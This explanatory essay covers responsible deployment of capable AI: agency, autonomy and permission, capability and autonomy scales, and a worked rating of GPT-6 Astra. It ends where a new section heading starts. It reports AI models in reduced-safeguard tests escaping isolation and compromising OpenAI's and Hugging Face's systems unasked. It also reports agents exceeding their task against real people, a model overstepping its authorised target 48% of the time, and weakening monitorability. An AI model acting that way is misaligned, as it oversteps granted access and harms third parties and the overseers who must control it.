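# Deploying highly capable AI responsibly and choosing how people and AI work together

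## What has to be decided when a very capable AI is deployed

Deploying an AI system means giving people or other software access to it for real use. The company that trained the system may deploy it to its own staff or to the public. Other organisations may deploy it by building it into their own products or office work. Each deployment involves deciding which system to use, who may use it, what it may do without asking, and who checks its work and can stop it.

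When AI systems only answered questions, a person read each answer and decided what to do about it, so what the system might do unasked hardly came up. Many systems now send messages, run code and make payments. A firm that wants one to handle its suppliers' invoices has to pick a model and decide which staff may give it instructions. It also has to decide whether the model may pay any invoice outright, pay only those below a set sum, or only prepare payments for a clerk to release. Somebody has to check the payments that were made and be able to freeze the account. A first-rate model that can pay any invoice, with nobody reading the statements, could easily do the firm more harm than a mediocre one whose payments all wait for a clerk.

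### Capability, power to act, autonomy and permission

The firm in this example wants an AI agent, meaning an AI system with tools that let it act. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the research and found no standard definition of the term. They note that OpenAI defines agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks on someone's behalf, while Anthropic defines them as systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use. This looseness causes practical problems. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which people were unsure what agents could do, and some misunderstood when they had to take over. A firm that buys "an agent" therefore learns little from the word and still has to find out which tools the system has and when it stops to ask.

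Capability is how well a system performs, usually by comparison with skilled adults. It does not determine how much the system can affect or how closely anyone watches it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates these last two properties, which other writers often treat as one. In the paper, agency is the capacity to form an intention, in a loose sense that covers software, and carry it out. An agent with few tools has little agency. Autonomy is the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user's involvement.

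In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has very little power to act, since it cannot browse the web. Yet it may run in the background all day, working through large volumes of sums unsupervised, which makes it highly autonomous. Another agent may have many tools but ask its user for feedback before going further. It has much more power to act but less autonomy.

The people in charge can therefore limit an agent's power to act and its autonomy separately. The firm with the invoices can withhold the login to its bank account, which reduces the agent's power to act, or it can hand over the login and require a clerk to approve each payment, which reduces the agent's autonomy. Without the login, the agent cannot pay a fraudulent invoice, however badly it misjudges one. But an approval rule works only if something reliably triggers the request and the clerk reads it before clicking.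 Feng and colleagues concede that an agent may have trouble telling which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval.

They also hold that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. Developers can instruct a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or safely let a much weaker one run alone on a simple, narrow job. This seems right, but it assumes that the agent will keep to the limits its developers set.

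Permission is what people have authorised a deployed system to do, and the system may be able to do much more. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal tests of the company's models' hacking skills, run with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. When a system can get past barriers, a written rule limits its behaviour only if the system follows the rule or something else enforces it.

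*Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), argues that capability and autonomy should be judged together. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The paper's central point about deployment is that greater capability makes new ways for people and AI to work together practical, but designers and users still have to choose among them and may do better with a less autonomous one.

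### Who makes each choice

The developer, the deployer and the user share the decisions. The developer trains the model. The deployer is the organisation that, in OpenAI's definition, serves models or AI-based applications to end users. The user gives the system its task. Feng and colleagues point out that the user may be another AI agent instead of a person. One company can fill more than one of these roles.

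The developer has the most say over which systems are available, and it can limit a system to certain users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two versions of one underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. A hospital laboratory that decides it needs Mythos must accept the developer's conditions on access, and it still has to decide which of its staff may log in. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, classes access control as a deployment safeguard, separate from changes to the model itself.

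The developer, the organisation that builds on its model and the user can all help decide what the system may do without asking. The developer decides which settings exist. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* covers two arrangements for organisations that build on its model: a person approves steps as the agent works, or the organisation writes approval rules into the system prompt, its standing instructions to the model. Users can also have considerable control. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots, always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects. The user sets a dot's goals, defines what it can do on its own and can add custom rules. A separate check runs before the dot acts.

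When several people set rules for an AI, those rules can conflict. A finance director may want a second review of every new supplier, while a clerk with dozens of requests to handle would happily approve them all in advance. The deploying organisation is best placed to decide whose rule prevails, because it knows the work and is accountable for the money. It can do so only if the developer has built a setting that lets it overrule individual users.

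The remaining choice is who checks the system and who can stop it. This choice concerns human oversight, which is a person's ability to understand, check, stop or reverse what a system does. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, uses "oversight" to mean auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it during use and investigating incidents afterwards. People do only part of this themselves. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers and deployers typically have one advanced AI agent review another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them.

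An automated monitor of this kind can raise an alarm, but oversight remains human only if a person receives the alarm and has the authority to act on it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one such arrangement for the company's own training and testing. When the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

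Responsibility for checking is also shared. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company has brought in four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) to evaluate its models' alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, as well as its safeguards and its monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that organisations building on a developer's model may also need to run their own filters and monitor their own end users. This division makes sense because a developer can spot a pattern of misuse across thousands of customers but has no way of knowing whether a particular supplier delivered the goods on an invoice, which the firm using the model can check by phoning.

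Developers also distinguish deployments by who receives the system. Internal deployment is use by the developer's own staff, often before anyone else has the model. External deployment is use by outsiders, and may widen step by step in a staged release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* assigns alignment tests and close monitoring to internal use, and protection against both misuse and misbehaviour at scale to external use. Internal use can be risky even when the users are known and trusted. OpenAI's August account of its monitoring puts internal deployments of its most advanced models among the highest-risk uses, since they can combine advanced capability with tools, sensitive systems and network access. In an internal deployment, the same company also builds the system, admits the users, sets the permissions and does the checking, unless it brings in outsiders.

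### Why greater capability makes the choices more pressing

In December 2026 the strongest systems can carry large technical projects from start to finish. Anthropic reported that, before their release in November, its newest models settled two unsolved questions about the physics of black holes, produced complete designs for three working electronic devices, and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？* (余, 2026), written for the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes a demonstration in which Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder, coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days without a break, and produced an operating system that starts up on a laptop. Results are less even in everyday professional work. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gave models tasks that its own staff regularly do, such as graphic design and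 planning research projects, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average score of 65% for the leading models. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the two that top Epoch's general index of capability, met the standard for an employee.

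An agent that works for days takes many more steps than one that answers a question, and any step can go wrong. Suppose each step has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful mistake. A ten-step task then goes wrong about 1% of the time, and a thousand-step task about 63% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Actual mistakes are not independent, and agents catch some of their own. Anthropic's *Claude Fable* describes the earlier Fable 5 as checking its own work over runs of several days. Better models should also make fewer mistakes per step, and Morris and colleagues expect the risk of incorrectly performed tasks to fall as systems reach expert level. Long runs will be safer than short runs used to be only if the reliability of each step improves faster than the number of steps grows.

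*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited staff use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Persistence helps such a model solve hard, open-ended problems, but it also gives the model more chances to take actions nobody wanted. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests. The example is a reason to use small internal deployments to find faults and to avoid relying on tests designed for models with shorter runs.

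How much damage a mistake does depends heavily on what the agent can reach. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), potential harm rises with an agent's access and the stakes of its setting. AISI reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents given internet access for one of its cybersecurity tests went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The same models could not have done this without a connection, so AISI's remedies included tighter controls on internet access.

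The work has also become harder for a person to check, partly because there is so much of it. No reviewer can read eight days of output from a thousand agents as fast as they produce it, and a team that hands over a whole project and looks only at the result may never see a bad decision made on the second day. The difficulty also depends on whether the checking can be automated. A formalised proof can be very long and still be easy to verify, because a proof-checking program tests every step. An operating system comes with no such check, so it may start up perfectly and still contain a security hole. Anyone deciding what an agent may do without asking therefore has to consider whether there is a practical way to tell good work from bad.

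The faults are also changing. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Fable 5.2 to be almost an artificial general intelligence, if the term covers only intellectual tasks done at a computer, but finds it well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He writes that these gaps are harder to describe because they no longer consist of simple errors or invented facts. A clerk can learn to look for a wrong total, but it is much less clear what the clerk should look for when the sums are right and the judgement behind them is poor.

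Automated monitors could make up for some of this, but they depend on features of the models that may not last. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) uses AISI's pre-release tests of advanced models to track the properties that let a monitor catch an agent doing something undesirable. Many of those properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. An organisation that replaces last year's model with a stronger one but keeps the same permissions and monitors may therefore end up with less oversight without having decided to reduce it.

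## Rating how capable the system is

An organisation that replaces one model with a stronger one needs to know how much stronger the new one is, and at which tasks. Developers publish test scores, but a firm that wants a model to handle its invoices learns little from a score of 98% on a mathematics test. In 2023 Morris and colleagues proposed a common scale that rates AI systems by comparing them with people.

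### The levels

The scale has two dimensions, performance and generality. Performance is how capable a system is, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. A narrow system handles one clearly defined task or a small set of them, while a general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks. These include metacognitive tasks, which involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

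| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2, as of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa | None yet |
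| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly; the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue; the Go program AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence |

The entries are the authors' own judgments, and "none yet" was still their view when they revised the paper in September 2025. They originally called Level 4 "Virtuoso", and older writing about the scale uses that name.

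At the Competent level and above, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. To be Competent at written English, a system has to match the median person who is literate and fluent in English, which is much harder than matching the median person in the world.

An agent that can run a firm's whole accounts department and do nothing else fits neither column of the table well. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats generality as a matter of degree. According to Lassiter and Bent, it proposes five levels, the highest being a system that can do every human cognitive task in every domain. It is fair to criticize the table for leaving out these degrees, but the criticism applies less to the definition behind it, since a range of tasks can be wider or narrower.

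### The principles behind the scale

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier accounts of AGI, starting with Turing's imitation game, and drew from them six principles for defining it. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so the system need not be conscious or think as people do. It should cover both generality and performance. It should require cognitive and metacognitive tasks but not physical ones, because a robot body widens what a system can do but is not essential. It should measure the system's potential, whether or not anyone has deployed it. It should use test tasks that resemble real ones people value (ecological validity). Finally, it should mark stages on the way to AGI rather than a single endpoint, much as the car industry grades driving automation.

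Under the principle of "potential, not deployment", Morris and colleagues rate a system on whether it has shown that it can do the tasks. They want to keep legal, social and ethical obstacles out of a measure of ability. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, defines AGI by success at economically valuable work. The law might forbid a system to practise as a solicitor for years after it became able to do the job, and a definition that counted only work actually done would exclude that system.

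The principle has a more practical benefit for deployers, because a rating that depended on deployment would come too late to help them decide whether to deploy. The principle also lets evaluators test dangerous skills, such as deception or advanced biochemistry, in an isolated environment. Morris and colleagues lean towards including such skills, though they acknowledge that a public test might help malicious developers train for them.

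The drawback is that tests of potential tend to show a system at its best. The authors estimated DALL-E 2, for example, at Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw, but thought it might be only Competent in practice, since most users could not write the prompts that got the best results. Skilled prompt writers were selling their prompts online. The principle of realistic testing should correct for such overestimates, and it is compatible with testing potential if evaluators try the system before release on real tasks, with ordinary users and the intended interface. That costs much more than running an automatic test, and the authors concede that open-ended, realistic tasks are hard to turn into benchmarks, the standard test sets that researchers use to compare models.

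EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) shows how much the set-up can affect a model's score. Both scores are for the same OpenAI model on the same test of unfamiliar abstract puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded the lower score with its standard harness (the software that connects a model to a task) and the higher one with an adapter for OpenAI's models. A firm can expect the higher score only if it runs the model in a similar way.

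In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools and giving the human comparison group the same tools. They admit that a model then seems to become more intelligent when somebody improves the software around it, even though the model itself has not changed.

### A worked rating

A system's overall level is the highest level it reaches on most tasks, though it may do better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore rated the models Level 1, or "Emerging AGI".

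Later assessments differ widely. Todd applied the scale in early 2026 in *Do we already have AGI?*. By then, models were superhuman at recalling information and expert at programming tasks lasting several hours. But Todd found them worse than almost everyone at learning from long experience, simple web navigation and managing anything that took more than a couple of days, and concluded that they fell short of Competent. Part of that list is already out of date, since Fable 5.2 has coordinated an eight-day software project. In September, OpenAI announced that its new GPT-6 Astra probably marked the onset of AGI by the company's own economic definition (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Morris and colleagues match that definition to their Exceptional level.

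Rating GPT-6 Astra step by step shows how such disagreements arise. The evaluator lists families of tasks, then estimates the model's level in each. The scores below come mostly from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and from *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Neither source ranks the model against skilled adults, so the levels are rough estimates.

| Task family | Evidence | Estimated level |
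|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematics | OpenAI reported 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test | Exceptional |
| Exploiting software flaws | OpenAI reported 100% on ExploitBench | Expert |
| Programming | Artificial Analysis gave it 67 on a coding index that Fable 5.1 led with 70 | Expert |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | EconoTimes reported 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up | Competent or Expert |
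| Operating ordinary software | OpenAI reported 72.6% on the OSWorld 2.0 test, at about 40 minutes a task | Competent |
| Everyday professional work | Hong found that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee | Emerging |
| Learning from experience over weeks | Todd judged early-2026 models worse than almost everyone | Emerging at best |

The model reaches at least Competent in five of the seven families. With the lower puzzle score, it reaches Expert in only three, so its overall level is Competent. With the higher puzzle score, it reaches Expert in four, which is a majority, so its overall level is Expert even though the model hasn't changed.

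The choice of families matters just as much. An evaluator who drops the last two rows, which are the hardest to test, also gets Expert. Another might reasonably think professional work deserves more than one row. If that evaluator splits it into four and finds the same weakness in each, the model is Competent in five of ten families. That is not a majority, so the overall level falls to Emerging.

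Morris and colleagues do not settle how many tasks count as "most" either. They write of a majority but expect the required share to be very high, though probably short of 100%, and decline to name a figure. If the share were 90%, the model would have to be Competent in all seven families, and it would again rate as Emerging. Competent seems the fairest single rating under the majority rule, but the separate levels are far more informative, and Morris and colleagues ask developers to publish them in each model's documentation.

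### Newer ways of measuring

Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since tried to measure this unevenness in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026). For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. This shows on a common scale how far the model is above or below people. Their "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of these results across all the tasks, so it is zero for a model that is better, or worse, than people by the same amount on every task. They cap each result before calculating the index, for instance at three standard deviations either way, so that one superhuman skill does not dominate it.

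Their worked example compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with people on two tasks. On a 2025 mathematics competition, the model scored 13.2 against a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, which puts it 1.99 standard deviations above the average. On visual puzzles it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, or 1.02 standard deviations below. If human scores follow a normal distribution, the model was roughly in the top 3% at mathematics and the bottom 16% at the puzzles, which would make it Expert at mathematics and less than Competent at visual reasoning. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, improved at both, but more at the puzzles, so the index fell from 1.50 to 0.91. These figures are meant only to illustrate the method, since two tasks are far too few to characterise a model. The human groups also differ, and the mathematics baseline comes from entrants to a selective contest for school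 pupils rather than from skilled adults.

The same paper treats the overall level as a floor of general ability, with stronger skills rising above it. Taken literally, this is stricter than the majority rule, because a single serious weakness would lower the overall level even if most skills were stronger.

Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, metacognition and social cognition, and propose to rate a system on each one instead of giving it an overall level. Each rating would be the percentage of people the system outperforms, based on a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. In specialised work, this group is easier to outperform than skilled adults. They find existing tests inadequate for several faculties, and Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, launched a public competition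 to build better ones.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), from outside Google DeepMind, also uses ten areas of cognition but combines them into one percentage, where 100% means matching a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory a critical weakness. Both models are now well behind the best, but their results show that a single percentage can hide large differences between areas. Todd notes that GPT-5 was near human level in reading, writing and mathematics, but far below it in memory and in handling images and sound.

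### Risks at each level

Morris and colleagues tie different risks to different levels. Below Expert, and for narrow systems at any level, they expect harm to come more from people misusing AI, accidentally or maliciously. Emerging and Competent systems may also do tasks incorrectly. At Expert, they expect that risk to shrink but economic disruption to grow, as AI becomes good enough to replace workers in one industry after another. They place most of the extreme dangers, up to human extinction, at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels, where a system might deceive its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal. Risk also depends on the order in which a system gains skills, because it might master chemical engineering before it can reason well about ethics.

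The claim that Expert systems make fewer errors is partly true by definition, since a system that outperforms nine in ten skilled adults at a task presumably makes fewer mistakes than most of them. But the rating ranks the system against people and doesn't measure how often it makes mistakes. If a typical clerk enters one invoice in 50 wrongly, a system could beat 90% of clerks and still get one in 100 wrong, which is 1,000 mistakes a year for a firm that handles 100,000 invoices annually. An Expert system may also be much weaker on a minority of tasks, and people tend to give more capable systems harder work.

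Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog distinguished systematic errors, in which a model consistently pursues the wrong goal, from incoherent ones, in which it takes nonsensical actions that serve no goal. Incoherent errors made up a growing share of the total as tasks became harder and the models reasoned for longer. This finding concerns the mix of errors, not their number, so it does not refute Morris and colleagues. But it suggests that deployers should keep checking for plain blunders when they move a capable system to harder tasks.

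AI may disrupt the economy before it reaches the Expert level. Morris, Altman and colleagues argue that a system with a floor at about the Competent level could replace workers in particular sectors if its strongest skills matched the work. They also suggest that very uneven systems will more often complement workers, who remain better at the system's weak points. They think a more even system might have little effect until it became cheaper than people, and then replace them quickly. They have not measured any of this, but the argument is persuasive because an employer cares whether a system can do a particular job and has little reason to care about its average across all cognitive tasks.

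The idea that risks below the Expert level come mainly from people looks weaker. Nobody told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face, and on a strict reading of the scale, today's models are still below Expert overall. Their hacking skill made the attack possible, and a model's hacking skill can far exceed its general level. Developers' safety policies therefore set separate thresholds for specific dangerous abilities.

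### Objections to the scale

Critics can fairly object that the scale has no accompanying test. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks to include and whether some, such as metacognitive ones, should be compulsory. They reply that these choices need many organisations and disciplines, and that a benchmark must keep growing because nobody can list everything a general system might do. They also point out that an evaluator can easily show that a system has not reached a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. This is a good way to refute an exaggerated claim, but confirming a level is much harder. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests of metacognition and learning, which are among the abilities that Morris and colleagues require of a general system.

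The human baseline is also unclear. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" is not well defined, because people differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed way to combine their abilities into one standard. Comparing systems only with skilled adults helps somewhat, but someone still has to decide who counts as skilled. Because few adults read Polish, a system might translate Polish contracts better than 95% of the world's adults but worse than every professional translator.

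The top level is also a problem because nobody can test every human being. Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile for their most demanding profile, partly because the uncertainty around the best score in a sample is hard to estimate. A deployer can avoid much of this problem by comparing the system with the people who would otherwise do the work, using their usual tools. Similarly, Morris and colleagues would compare self-driving cars with drivers who have modern safety aids.

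A different worry is that the eight people who wrote the scale all worked at Google DeepMind, which builds some of the systems it rates. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that whoever defines AGI also determines when a company can announce its arrival, and that the announcement can change valuations and trigger or delay regulation. On this view, an author with a stake in the definition may still be right, but the public needs to know who wrote it, who certifies that a system meets it and who may change it.

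In their defence, the authors rated Google's own chatbots no higher than competitors' and asked for outside help in building a benchmark. Burnell and colleagues go further and want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. OpenAI's announcement shows why an outside audit matters, because the company applied a definition it had written itself. According to EconoTimes, it also published no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, a test of economically valuable work directly relevant to that definition.

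### What a deployer can learn from a rating

A rating is most useful for ruling out uses of the system, as long as it gives separate levels for different kinds of task. If a system is rated only Emerging at bookkeeping, a firm has no good reason to let it handle invoices alone, however good it is at mathematics. A rating of Expert at bookkeeping would justify a trial, but it would not show how well the system handles that firm's invoices.

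The reason, according to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), is that generative AI's errors are often local and hard to see. A small change in wording or formatting can turn a good answer into a bad one, so people may struggle to get useful work out of a model whose average results are excellent. The paper cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. Burnell and colleagues insist that anyone deploying a system test it on the important parts of the actual job. The firm could give the system last year's invoices, including the fraudulent ones, and compare its decisions with the clerks'.

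A capability rating also doesn't measure how a system tends to behave. GPT-6 Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, both score 61 on Artificial Analysis's general intelligence index. OpenAI tested whether each model would go beyond its authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI designed this test itself and ran Sol without the safeguards that customers' versions have, so the difference in ordinary use may well be smaller. But a firm deciding what either model may do without asking would learn more from that comparison than from their identical intelligence scores.

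## Choosing the roles of the person and the AI

A firm that finds a model good at bookkeeping still has to decide how to divide the work between the model and its clerks. The clerks could keep the books themselves and ask the model about odd items, or they could hand over the whole job and step in only when the model gets stuck. Morris and colleagues describe such arrangements with six levels of autonomy, alongside their scale of capability.

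### The six autonomy levels

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | Capability expected to unlock it | New risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil; typing in a text editor | None | None beyond existing ones |
| 1: AI as a tool | The person controls the task and automates routine parts | Checking grammar; translating a sign with an app | Possible with Emerging narrow AI; likely with Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills; disruption of established industries |
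| 2: AI as a consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | Summarising documents; generating code | Possible with Competent narrow AI; likely with Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust; radicalisation; targeted manipulation |
| 3: AI as a collaborator | Person and AI work as equals and coordinate goals and tasks | Training at chess with a chess-playing AI | Possible with Emerging AGI; likely with Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Treating the AI as a person; rapid social change |
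| 4: AI as an expert | The AI leads; the person gives guidance or does parts of the task | Advancing science with AI, as in predicting protein shapes | Possible with Exceptional narrow AI; likely with Expert AGI | Mass job losses; society-wide listlessness; a decline in humans' special status |
| 5: AI as an agent | The AI works fully autonomously | A personal assistant that runs by itself | Likely with Exceptional AGI or artificial superintelligence | Misalignment; concentration of power |

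A capability level "unlocks" an arrangement here if it makes it possible or likely that people will deploy and adopt that arrangement successfully. The entries are predictions and are not based on experiments. The level they list tends to be higher for narrow AI than for general AI, because a chatbot rated Emerging overall may be Competent or even Expert at summarising documents, which is enough to make it a useful consultant on them.

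Two of the role names also have other meanings. "Expert" is a role at Level 4 but a measure of skill on the capability scale, and a model with Expert skill can work as just a tool. "Agent" at Level 5 means a fully autonomous system, so a product that stops to ask its user for directions falls below that level even if its maker sells it as an AI agent.

The paper's other examples help explain some of the risks. At Level 2, recommender systems that choose most of what a person watches could radicalise or manipulate viewers. At Level 3, some users may grow attached to AI-generated characters they socialise with for entertainment. The risks at lower levels remain at higher ones, so a firm whose model leads the bookkeeping should worry about over-trust at least as much as one whose clerks only consult it.

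### Unlocked, but not determined

Morris and colleagues write that AI capabilities "unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them". A lack of capability can rule out an arrangement. For example, a model that misreads contracts is no use as a consultant on them.

As AI becomes more capable, people can still choose earlier ways of working, including using no AI at all. Morris and colleagues give four reasons for using none: education, enjoyment, assessment and safety. In their example, even if fully self-driving cars were common, a learner would still need an ordinary car to practise in, and an examiner would need one for the driving test. Enthusiasts would drive for pleasure, and a person might have to take the wheel if the sensors failed or the weather became extreme. The firm with the invoices has similar reasons to do some work without AI, since a trainee who has never matched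 an invoice to an order by hand will find it hard to tell whether a model has done so properly.

According to Morris and colleagues, the upper levels (Collaborator, Expert and Agent) may work well only if the system is strong at metacognition and social understanding, which includes knowing when to ask a person for help. Knowing when to ask depends partly on calibration, which is how accurately a system can predict and judge its own performance.

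Suppose two models each process 1,000 invoices, get 20 wrong, and refer 50 to a clerk who corrects any mistakes. A well-calibrated model might refer 18 of its 20 mistakes, leaving only two uncorrected. A model that chose its referrals at random would refer about one, leaving about 19. Both models are equally accurate before the clerk's corrections, but it would be far safer to let the well-calibrated one work alone between referrals.

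Morris and colleagues include this skill in their description of Level 5, a fully autonomous AI that behaves as people intend without continuous oversight but consults them when necessary. Calling a system Level 5 is therefore partly a judgement about its quality. If a firm switches off every approval prompt (a request that a person allow one action before the agent takes it), an unreliable model will run unsupervised, but it will not meet the description of Level 5.

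### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues name their levels after what the user does. To show that autonomy is a design choice, they imagine one agent whose model, tools and surroundings stay the same at every level. The agent shares a computer with its user and can operate the screen, browse the web, run code and write documents. The user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

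With the **user as operator**, the user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report if asked, and offers to complete lines of code once the user starts analysing data. It takes no action unless the user requests or approves it.

With the **user as collaborator**, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly. The user might handle the hypotheses and data analysis and assign the reading to the agent. They work in parallel and share a document. When the agent finds an article behind a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip it. If the agent starts searching in circles or inventing references, the user can take over its work.

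With the **user as consultant**, the agent plans the project and carries out most of it. It asks the user which areas to explore further and whether its references are reliable. A user who wants to postpone the data analysis, for example, has to tell the agent, which then revises the plan. The user can pause the agent, comment on its findings and request changes, but may be unable to edit the work or take control.

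When the **user is an approver**, they can specify at the start which actions need permission, such as logging in to a website. The agent displays its plan without inviting comments and chooses the datasets itself. It contacts the user when it needs a password or an access key for an analysis tool, and to confirm the format of the final report. If the user cannot supply the key, the agent finds another way to do the analysis.

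With the **user as observer**, the agent does everything. It changes its plan when it runs into obstacles, analyses the data, draws the charts and rewrites the report several times. The user can read a log of its activity and shut it down with an emergency switch, but cannot otherwise influence the work.

People probably lose the most control when they move from collaborator to consultant. A collaborator who spots a wrong figure can correct it directly, whereas a consultant has to describe the error and then check that the agent has fixed it, along with any conclusions that relied on it. The burden of learning also shifts from the person to the agent. A collaborator has to learn which jobs the agent does well, but an agent working with a consultant has to learn what that person knows and when to ask.

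Feng and colleagues doubt that the observer arrangement is worth its risks in most cases, since small errors can build up over many steps. They make exceptions for agents working in a closed environment, where their actions cannot affect the outside world, and for material so complex that a person's contributions would make the result worse. The first exception is easier to defend, because developers can check whether an environment is closed more easily than they can prove that a person would make the result worse.

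### Comparing the two schemes

The scales match only roughly, and the numbers do not line up.

| What the person does | Role of the AI (Morris and colleagues) | Role of the user (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Works without AI | 0: No AI | Not covered |
| Runs the task and automates routine parts | 1: Tool | 1: Operator |
| Runs the task and asks the AI for substantial help | 2: Consultant | 1: Operator |
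| Shares the planning and the work | 3: Collaborator | 2: Collaborator |
| Advises while the AI leads | 4: Expert | 3: Consultant |
| Approves certain actions and clears obstacles | 4 or 5, depending on how much the AI decides alone | 4: Approver |
| Watches, with only an off switch | 5: Agent, if the AI is reliable enough | 5: Observer |

"Consultant" means opposite things in the two schemes. In one, a person runs the task and consults the AI, while in the other, the AI runs the task and consults the person. If a firm's policy allowed AI to work "at consultant level", one department could reasonably conclude that its staff must lead every task, and another that its staff need only answer the AI's questions. A policy can prevent this confusion by stating who plans, who acts and who can take over.

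The schemes also differ at their highest level. The Level 5 agent that Morris and colleagues describe still consults people when it needs to, while the Level 5 user in Feng and colleagues' scheme is an observer with no way to contribute. A reliable assistant that ran for days and asked its owner only before spending a large sum could be Level 5 on the first scale and Level 4 on the second. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI agent, so a system labeled "user as approver" may have no person approving its actions.

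One proposal is for an outside body to issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent will operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or surroundings, because a new tool may change when the agent stops to ask for help. Testers would first run the agent on a set of tasks without help, and rate it Level 5 if it reached a chosen success rate. If it fell short, they would repeat the tests with a user who gave approvals, then with one who gave advice, and keep adding help until the agent succeeded.

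This test fits poorly with the idea that autonomy is separate from capability, because it measures how much help an agent needs. A weak agent whose developer gave it no way to consult anyone would fail the unaided round and miss a Level 5 rating, even though it would run with no one involved when in use. A certificate ought to show this, and an inspection of the agent's controls would detect it.

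### Setting permission separately from capability

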